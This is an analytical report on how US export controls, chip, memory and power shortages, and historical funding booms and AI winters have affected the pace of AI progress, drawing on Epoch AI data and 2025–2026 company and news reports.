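Individual Chinese chips have improved a lot relative to Western ones. In 2018 the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one, but by mid-2025 Nvidia's B200 was only three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. China's main shortfall is now in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei's chips are still a third as fast as Nvidia's, it will make about one chip for every eight that Nvidia makes.

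Even Huawei's past output overstates what Chinese factories can make. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that, after the controls took effect, TSMC made more than 2 million of the main silicon dies for the Ascend 910B and shipped them to shell companies acting for Huawei. That is ten years of production at the 2024 rate of 200,000 chips a year. So some of the supply that seemed domestic came through another leak in the controls. TSMC has since stopped shipments to the customer involved.

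Software is a further obstacle. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, are more than fifteen years old and widely compatible. Huawei's equivalent dates from 2019, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware, and the first model reported to have been trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared only in January 2024.

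Many Chinese companies therefore run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. This makes domestic chips more useful for Chinese AI progress than their quality suggests, because each one used to serve customers may free a better chip for research. In theory, the Ascend chips Huawei planned for 2025 could perform 10²⁸ operations a year, enough to train about twenty models the size of Grok 4. In practice, dozens of developers share the chips and use them much of the time to serve customers, and large clusters of them run inefficiently.

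### How the lag moved

Chinese models have lagged behind US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The longest gap was most likely the time it took a Chinese model to match GPT-4. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, before the first export controls existed, so the controls did not create that lead, although they may have prolonged it.

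Epoch's scores show the lag in more detail from 2025. The table pairs each of several leading Chinese models with an earlier American model that scored higher on the ECI. The lag is the time between the two releases, and it could be longer if an even earlier American model also scored higher.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Earlier US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 141.8 | o1, December 2024 | 5 months |
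| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |

The three-month figure is below Epoch's minimum of four, probably because the lag was counted differently. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and counting from then would add four months.

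For five months in the second half of 2025, three of China's strongest developers released flagship models that scored about the same, while the frontier rose by about seven points. Then Moonshot gained more than six points in under six months. These changes don't match the timing of the export rules. China's lag was shortest in July 2025, after three months in which it could not buy H20s, and grew after sales were due to resume.

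The obvious explanation is that export controls take time to affect models. Most of the chips used for a model released in July 2025 had arrived long before the H20 freeze, and some dated from the year when the H800 was legal. The stall in late 2025 could be a delayed effect of the 2023 revision, the H20 freeze, or neither. It also depends heavily on when American companies released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The scores are too imprecise to show whether a rule added two months to the lag. Epoch's interval for Qwen3-Max, for example, runs from 140 to 153, which covers everything from a model of early 2025 to the frontier at the end of that year.

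### Why a large gap in compute gives a small lag

The two countries are much further apart in training compute. Kimi K2 Thinking took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. GPT-5 took about sixteen times as many, and Grok 4 roughly 120 times as many. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, growing sixteenfold takes 28 months, so a lag of seven months looks far too short.

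Whitfill and colleagues measured a relationship that explains part of the puzzle: ten times the training compute makes the time horizon only 2.8 times as long. By that rule, a sixteenfold compute gap shortens the horizon by a factor of about 3.4, or 1.8 doublings. That is nearly 13 months of progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, and a little over six at the late 2026 rate of one every 3.6 months. So even with identical methods, a follower with a sixteenth of the compute might be only six to 13 months behind. The observed lag is at the short end of that range, so there is still something left to explain, but much less than the raw compute ratio implies.

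Two of those explanations are about methods. Chinese developers have become very good at getting capability out of little compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in the summer of 2025, was trained with 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations and scores 139.6. Qwen3-235B Thinking, released the month before, used almost exactly the same compute and scores 145.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI built its model to be cheap to run, but a gap of nearly six points is large.

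It could also come from distillation, since the follower's compute total excludes the compute used to develop the American model. The data don't distinguish distillation from clever methods of the follower's own, but the two have very different implications for policy. A follower can keep using its own methods whatever the leader does, whereas distillation depends on access to the leader's model and can never take the follower far past it.

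Stockpiles also hide the effect for a while. The rules have mostly stopped new purchases and left existing chips running, so a developer that bought heavily in 2023 would notice the loss only as its rivals moved to newer hardware.

Differences in funding have the opposite effect and make the controls look more effective than they were. Chinese companies have had less money to spend on AI, so they would have trailed in compute even without controls. Suppose they would have had a quarter of the American leaders' compute without controls and have a sixteenth with them. By the same rule of thumb, the controls would then account for half the lag, or three to six months, and the lack of money for the other half. No one knows the true split, and it has probably changed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said as early as 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money.

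### Did the controls backfire?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It scores 139.3 on the ECI, slightly above Grok 3, which came out a month later and took nearly ninety times the compute to train. Unlike R1, the version of Grok 3 that Epoch tested did not reason at length before answering. Within days of R1's release, many people concluded that the controls had failed, and some that they had made things worse. John Villasenor argued along these lines for the Brookings Institution, saying that Chinese engineers had a strong reason to find efficient methods because they had fewer of the best chips, and that they had found them.

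Lennart Heim, of the research organisation RAND, answered this kind of argument the same month. He said DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that the first version of the rules failed to stop, so its success was little evidence of what the tighter version would do. Export controls also take years to have their full effect, as the chips already in the country age. And a company needs much more compute than one famous training run uses, because it also has to run experiments beforehand and serve customers afterwards.

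Heim has the stronger argument. For the controls to have backfired, the efficiency gains they forced would have to outweigh the compute they took away. If they cut a developer's compute to a quarter, its methods would need to become more than four times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which is well over a year of ordinary progress in pretraining. DeepSeek would have had good reason to save compute even without the controls, since every developer is short of it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest improvements in method help mainly at large scale, which also counts against the idea that scarcity is good for research.

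A weaker version of the claim holds up. Controls probably pushed Chinese companies towards efficient designs and gave Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had. In May 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50%, from about 90% before the controls. A domestic industry with guaranteed buyers may improve faster, which could shorten how long the controls work. But efficient methods spread to other countries. DeepSeek published its model and much of its technique, and American companies could apply the same ideas with many times as many chips.

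### November 2026

The strongest signs that export controls slow Chinese developers all appeared within about ten days in the second half of November 2026, and most of them are forecasts.

Tencent had been releasing a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026). On an earnings call on 18 November, its president, Martin Lau, said that rented and owned compute were now constrained and that training would inevitably suffer. 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports that the next version might take longer. Lau added that Tencent was using compute more efficiently every year and that Chinese suppliers would gradually take on more of the work of running models.

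Tencent ran short of computing power even though it had the money to buy more. According to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), the company went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash in June to 13.7 billion of net debt in September as it bought computing power. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments, so it prepaid about 86 billion yuan ($12 billion). Some of the prepaid contracts for compute then fell through. The rule has not yet affected Tencent's cloud revenue, and the company has begun renting out chips to others, which suggests that the shortage is specifically of the large Nvidia clusters it uses for training.

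Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November. The model is late, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times that cites people familiar with the matter. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Z.AI claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.AI has lost relatively little capability from the delay to GLM-5.5.

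In the same report, Moonshot estimates that the time between major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas compute, which had not happened. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds DeepSeek to the companies with stalled flagship models. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028.

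Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months, which is consistent with Moonshot's estimate. A developer that starts five months behind and moves at half the frontier's speed loses half a month every month, so it would be nine months behind after eight months. But nine months is only two more than the average since 2023 and well inside the range Epoch has recorded, so a nine-month lag in the summer of 2027 would not by itself prove that the rule caused it.

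### Chips or distillation

Z.AI's model was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused the whole delay. Existing foreign data centres also have until February to get their licences, so most of any loss of rented compute will come after that. For now, this favours distillation as the cause of Z.AI's delay. But Tencent blamed chips, and because the rule was expected, a data-centre operator might have turned Chinese customers away in October.

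Better dates would not fully solve the problem, because the effects of the two measures multiply. Suppose a developer can use 100 units of compute a year and needs 100 to train its next model, but distillation halves the requirement, so it releases a model every six months. Losing either distillation or half its compute would lengthen that to 12 months, and losing both would lengthen it to 24. Of the 18 extra months, each measure alone would add six. The other six occur only when both measures are in place, so they cannot be assigned to chips or to distillation.

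Comparing companies would help separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the rule. The safeguards should mainly hurt developers that train mostly on chips in China and had relied on American models for their data, while the rule should mainly hurt those that rent chips abroad and make their own data, and only after February. But Chinese companies have strong reasons to hide both where their chips are and whose models' answers they trained on. Public statements also need some discounting. Tencent was explaining weak profits to investors, and a chip shortage imposed by a foreign government was a convenient explanation. American developers want protection from distillation, so they benefit from reports that the safeguards work.

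Lau forecasts in 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) that the American embargo will slow AI down but that domestic supply will catch up. Alibaba's date of 2028 implies something similar. Given Huawei's output, fully replacing Nvidia's chips by then looks optimistic, but replacing enough of them to run finished models looks realistic.

### What happens to the leader

American models stayed in the lead and the frontier rose by 32 points on the ECI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, with controls on China in force throughout. Slowing Chinese AI did not slow the frontier, and there was little reason to expect it to, since the controls took nothing away from American developers.

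The controls may even have given American companies slightly more compute. When Chinese tenants leave a data centre, its chips become available to other customers. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been sounding out American clients, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. This 7% fall could have several causes, but prices moved in the direction one would expect. The licensing policy of January 2026 also favoured American customers, because exporters had to show that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity those customers needed. If compute drives progress as strongly as the growth equations imply, moving chips from Chinese companies to the leading American ones speeds up the frontier, though probably by very little, given how many chips American companies already have.

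The controls could matter more through their effect on the leader's decisions. A company nine months ahead of its nearest foreign rival can spend three months testing a model before release and still be ahead, but one that is three months ahead may feel that it can't. On this view, a longer Chinese lag makes it easier for frontier developers to slow down voluntarily. But leaders who think the controls have opened a temporary lead, one that Chinese chipmakers will close by 2028, have a reason to race while it lasts. A lead over China also doesn't reduce competition among American developers, and for most of them the nearest competitor is another American company a few weeks behind.

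## Shortages of chips, memory and power

Export controls took chips away from developers who were already behind. A worldwide shortage can also affect the leaders, so it is a better test of whether compute limits progress at the frontier. The test is still imperfect because heavy demand from AI companies started most of these shortages, so supply tends to be tightest when spending and research effort are growing fastest.

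### Where the supply chain can choke

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. TSMC first etches the logic, the part that does the arithmetic, onto silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds a model's data and feeds it to the logic at high speed. TSMC then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

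In 2025, advanced logic was easier for AI chip designers to get than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging that year but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Makers of phones and computers buy much of the remaining logic, so an AI chip designer that needs more can outbid them. HBM and advanced packaging already go almost entirely to AI, so getting more of them requires new production lines.

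| Input | Time to add capacity | When it was scarcest |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | two to four years for a new plant | expected to tighten over the next few years |
| Advanced packaging | about a year to double | late 2024 and early 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about two years or more for a new plant | since 2025, probably through 2027 |
| Grid connection | often several years | depends on the site |
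| Data centre | usually years, 122 days at the fastest | depends on the site |

The times for factories and grid connections are rough, and individual projects vary a lot.

A change in supply also takes months to reach developers. TSMC makes a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Installing new hardware took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. A shortage of wafers in January would therefore reach data centres between May and August.

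### From the H100 shortage to the memory shortage

The success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, which had just gone on sale. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 of them in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the fourth. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion to $47.5 billion in one fiscal year, also according to Epoch AI. Buyers still faced waits of many months, and nobody knows how many more chips they would have bought. Prices are a poor guide to the size of the shortfall because Nvidia rationed chips largely by waiting list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers in 2023 that a lack of chips was holding up wider access to a long-document version of GPT-4 and to customised models. Both delays affected products built on a model that OpenAI had already finished. The shortage eased during 2024, as Nvidia's sales passed half a million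 H100s a quarter.

Packaging was the next limit. TSMC could package roughly 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that this growth relieved the bottleneck during 2025. But the market-research firm TrendForce finds that the packaging shortage has persisted and spread to equipment and materials, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*.

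Memory then became the scarcest input, partly because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. The four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Higher prices spread to phones, cars and game consoles, whose makers buy memory from the same companies. All three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and some customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

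The shortage would have been worse for American chip designers without export controls. Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American rules stopped the trade. That was nearly 8% of global HBM sales for the year. Once the rules took effect, American designers could buy the supply that would have gone to China.

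Even so, chip production kept rising quickly. The total computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The memory shortage probably still kept growth below what buyers wanted.

### Power and places to build

The best-documented power shortage is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus data centres. Fortune (2024) reported that the first, with 100,000 H100s, took 122 days to build. The local utility needed a new substation to deliver even the first 150 megawatts, according to Fortune (2025), so xAI ran temporary generators in the meantime. For Colossus 2, xAI bought an old power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where, according to SemiAnalysis, regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without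 a permit.

Generators can therefore replace a grid connection for a while, at a price that is modest for the industry. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company*, reports that Musk paid about $1 billion for a fleet of mobile turbines able to produce more than a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. The turbines would add about 3% to a cost like that, before fuel, which a developer with billions of dollars' worth of idle chips would readily pay.

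Engineering on-site power is harder. *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the data centre's fluctuating load damaged the turbines and forced xAI back to the grid, with gas and batteries as backup. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt training cluster, but 3DTested reports satellite evidence of only 350 megawatts of cooling. Musk said in late November that a new grid link would add almost another gigawatt, but *SpaceX Colossus 2* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the utility has not confirmed the amount or a date.

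Building fast also made the sites fragile. 杨 reports in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式* that frequent early power cuts stopped researchers' work for hours and destroyed some training progress. In September 2026 construction work hit a power line and took some Grok models offline. Bell (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* that the failure also affected companies that rent computing power from SpaceX. A few lost hours hardly matter to the pace of AI, but the new managers want more backup equipment and longer testing before a site opens, which could slow expansion considerably.

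Local opposition is another possible limit. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, describes fights over the turbines' permits and pollution, and Owen mentions a moratorium, or temporary ban, on new data centres in New York. A local moratorium can stop a particular building, but the chips can go to another site, just as xAI's power generation went to Mississippi. It would then delay only the companies that had planned to build there, by the months they lost in moving. A nationwide moratorium would be far more serious. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so there would not be enough sites ready elsewhere.

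### The late models of 2026

Google, Meta and xAI all missed release dates for important models in 2026. If shortages were slowing the frontier directly, the effect should be easiest to see in these delays.

Google was months behind schedule with Gemini 3.5 Pro in July. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) attributes the delay to work on the model's capabilities, particularly in coding. Meta postponed the release of a model code-named Avocado from mid-March to May at the earliest. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the model had trailed the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing.

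xAI's delay is the longest. Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026, and in November Musk thought it might need another two or three months. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that the company spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training and running models. It was not short of chips. SpaceX rented the whole of Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, after slow connections and mismatched chips made the site hard to use together with its other data centres, as Constantin reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). The rental moved scarce compute from a company that was struggling to use it to one at the frontier, and may well have sped the frontier up.

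A shortage did delay work at Meta, which was buying access to Google's Gemini models. Around March, Google told Meta that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted, which held up some of Meta's internal AI projects, according to The News International's *Google Gemini AI capacity shortage delays Meta's AI projects* (2026). Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, according to Constantin's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026).

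Weak results or software problems reportedly delayed all three models. That does not completely rule out hardware shortages as a cause, because a team with more compute for experiments might have fixed a weak model sooner. But Google's flagship was late even though the company owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company.

### Slower chip growth, faster progress

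The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold during 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is a fall from about 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3. If capability growth were proportional to growth in chip sales, progress should have slowed by half.

Frontier AI progress sped up in 2024 rather than slowing. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster that April. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the rates as 8.2 points a year before the change and 15.5 after it. Epoch AI also finds that growth in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, became 40% faster that October.

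This is a less serious problem than it appears for the growth model of Whitfill and colleagues, which ties capability to compute. Their model concerns a leading developer's research compute, and world chip sales are a poor proxy for that. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for several measures of compute, which have grown at different rates.

| Measure of computing power | Period | Growth per year |
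|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6 times |
| Chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| World stock of chips | 2025 | about 3 times |
| World stock of chips | year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times |
| OpenAI's compute | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 4 times |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| World capacity to run AI agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times |

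Developers use all the chips they have, including those from earlier years, so the stock matters more than annual sales. After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster than sales for a while. Suppose the world has 1 unit of chips and buys 6 more in one year, 15 in the next and 37.5 in the year after, so that sales grow 2.5-fold a year. The stock grows 3.1-fold, from 7 to 22, and then 2.7-fold, to 59.5. This explains part of the puzzle for 2024 and 2025, but by 2026 the stock and sales were growing at almost the same rate.

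The 2023 surge may also have taken time to affect finished models. H100 sales started climbing about a year before the ECI sped up, which is a plausible amount of time to install chips, run experiments and train a new model. The usual explanation for the speedup is reasoning models, but OpenAI released its first one in September 2024, five months after Epoch's date for the change. This timing is weak evidence that the H100s had a delayed effect, because no one can date a change in a noisy trend to the month, and METR's October date fits reasoning models better.

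The leading companies' growing share of AI compute explains more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its compute roughly quadrupled each year while growth in world chip sales was slowing. At the end of 2025, OpenAI still used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute, so it had plenty of room to take a larger share. Anthropic has grown faster from a smaller base. Its compute spending has risen about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

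The slowdown in compute growth that was expected to slow progress never happened at OpenAI. Steady fourfold growth in compute would be expected to produce steady progress, so it explains why progress did not slow, but not why it accelerated. The figures also combine compute for research with compute for serving customers, and research compute alone may have grown at a different rate.

Newer chips may account for some of the acceleration, because they suit the new methods better than you would expect from their arithmetic speed. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. Long chains of reasoning therefore depend heavily on memory speed, and so does reinforcement learning, which requires the model to write many attempts. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power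 grew 2.6-fold. But that measurement covers the year to mid-2026, so it can help explain why fast progress continued but not why it began in 2024.

That leaves better methods, including reasoning itself, as the most likely main cause of the acceleration. For example, Meta says it rebuilt its AI software and methods in nine months and can now match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute (Fortune, 2026). Some of that gain probably came from adopting techniques that rivals already used. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that better methods may depend on large experiments, so the contribution of methods is not fully separate from that of chips.

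The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the leading developers' own compute grew more slowly. It does show that growth in world chip production can slow for at least two years without affecting the frontier. A better test may come when the two leaders hold most of the world's compute, because theirs can then grow little faster than chip production. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI expects continued fourfold growth to require capital spending to more than double each year by then, but it does not predict a sudden halt.

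### Who a shortage hits first

The leaders' room to grow also determines who loses when supply tightens. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which the two leaders have 20, and they will pay whatever it takes to quadruple their share to 80 units. If the world's total triples to 300, everyone else goes from 80 to 220. If a shortage holds the total to 200, the leaders can still get their 80, and everyone else bears the whole loss, getting 120 instead of 220. If the total doubled again the next year, the leaders could quadruple again, to 320 out of 400, and everyone else would drop to 80. The leaders could keep growing at that speed until the third year, when the world would have too few chips.

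Real markets are less extreme, but they work in the same direction. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. After such a rise, a university group with a fixed grant gets 23% less compute, while a company that triples its spending gets 2.3 times as much as before. Large buyers can also sign contracts years ahead and pay suppliers to expand, which a small company cannot do.

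In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI expects the pressure on users to grow. Demand for tokens seems to be rising about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a given model rises 3.4-fold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus of capacity would disappear in about 18 months. Epoch AI expects those willing to pay to bid up the price of the best models, and most people to move to smaller, cheaper ones. These smaller models are improving fast enough that they would soon match today's frontier.

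An attempt to slow frontier AI development by limiting chip production would have the same problem. A moderate limit would first take compute from universities, start-ups and ordinary cloud customers. To affect the leading companies quickly, the limit would have to be severe, or restrict how much compute any one company could use.

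## Funding booms and busts

Money can relieve most shortages, but not immediately. AI companies spend it on chips, experiments that run on those chips, and researchers who design the experiments. A new data centre usually takes one to three years from the decision to invest to the first training run, so most of the data centres that investors paid for in 2026 will affect the models of 2027 to 2029. A bust would also take time to affect models, because owners tend to finish half-built data centres.

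Renting compute is faster than building it. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In its share prospectus, described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company warns that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Renting existing chips only moves them from one user to another, so in its first year a funding boom mainly changes who gets the world's compute. It affects the total supply only later.

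The best-known declines in AI funding are the "AI winters", when interest in the field also fell. The archived encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates the two major ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93.

### The winter of the 1970s

In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a survey of AI that it had commissioned. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the survey a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He approved of factory automation and computer studies of the brain, but the Royal Society (2025) describes him as far more dismissive of AI research itself. The council published the survey in 1973, and British AI research then shrank sharply.

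In the United States, most of the money came from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA). The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the military from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" military use. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Lighthill's criticisms also led the Pentagon to review its AI programme. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular.

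The losses were narrower than the word "winter" suggests. The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for the three leading laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, did not "cease or even diminish much", although the agency demanded more interim reports and practical results. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, a period that most accounts treat as the worst of the winter.

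Speech recognition research continued after a major funding cut. DARPA spent $3 million a year on it from 1971, then ended the programme after five years without the planned follow-up, and did not return on a large scale until 1984. IBM carried on. Two researchers from the DARPA programme, James and Janet Baker, joined IBM in 1975 and built a program that could recognise continuous speech, but it needed about an hour of mainframe time per sentence. If a sentence lasts five seconds, the program was about 700 times too slow for real time, a gap of nine and a half doublings of computer speed. At one doubling every 21 months, closing that gap takes 17 years. The Bakers' own company, Dragon Systems, released its first continuous dictation product for desktop computers in 1997, roughly when this crude calculation would predict. More grants might have produced better methods sooner, but funding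 for speech research could not have made ordinary computers hundreds of times faster.

### The winter of the late 1980s

The next boom centred on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of hand-written rules to a specialist's task. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on AI and fast computers, with a self-driving army vehicle among its goals. Start-ups sold expert-system software and expensive workstations built to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Phillips (1999) studied two of the workstation makers, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., in *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

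The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, after ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun became good enough to replace them. Expert systems also disappointed customers. The computer maker DEC estimated that its systems saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain them, Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). Few companies could afford that. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on the army vehicle and moved its computing money towards large numerical problems such as weather modelling.

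Federal spending fell later than the market did. The National Research Council gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Year | All federal AI research | DARPA's basic AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | 22 |
| 1985 | 157 | 34 |
| 1986 | 252 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 36 |

Total funding was still rising in 1988, a year after the AI winter is usually said to have begun, though funding for DARPA's basic research had already fallen by 18%. The agency's annual information-sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

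Much AI work continued through the busts. Researchers kept working on neural networks under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and South Korea's AI funding and publications rose steadily. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because patent rules changed. Neural networks, the technology behind today's models, lost prestige and grants, but computers kept getting better and cheaper because banks, offices and home users were paying for them.

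### Whether a winter shows in the compute record

If the AI winters slowed AI by limiting compute, systems built in those years should have used less compute than the trend predicts. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems, the earliest from 1952, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) |
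|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) |
| Late 2015 to 2022, largest systems | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) |

A single trend in compute fits the whole period from 1952 to 2010, with no visible dip for either AI winter. But the data include only 19 systems, about one every three years. A six-year halt in compute growth would have left systems at about a tenth of the trend. The fit's R² of 0.77 over nearly ten orders of magnitude implies that individual systems typically miss the trend by at least a factor of ten, so the data can't rule out a severe winter.

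Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles roughly every two years (Moore's law). Spending per training run evidently rose little, so most of the growth came from cheaper computers, and cuts to AI grants could hardly have slowed it.

After 2010, training compute grew 4.3-fold a year. If computers kept improving at the old rate of about 1.5-fold a year, nearly threefold a year must have come from larger budgets and other changes, such as longer training runs. Starting in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, some companies trained systems with about 100 times the compute of ordinary ones. Sevilla and colleagues think larger corporate budgets made this possible. This jump is the clearest sign in the record that money can change how fast compute grows, although companies were willing to spend more because neural networks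 had started to work.

### The present boom

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Much of that went on AI, though the total also covers their other businesses. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so supply limited at least some of the spending.

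The two leading AI developers are in very different financial positions. The table shows their third-quarter results, from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) and from Nolan.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
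| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |

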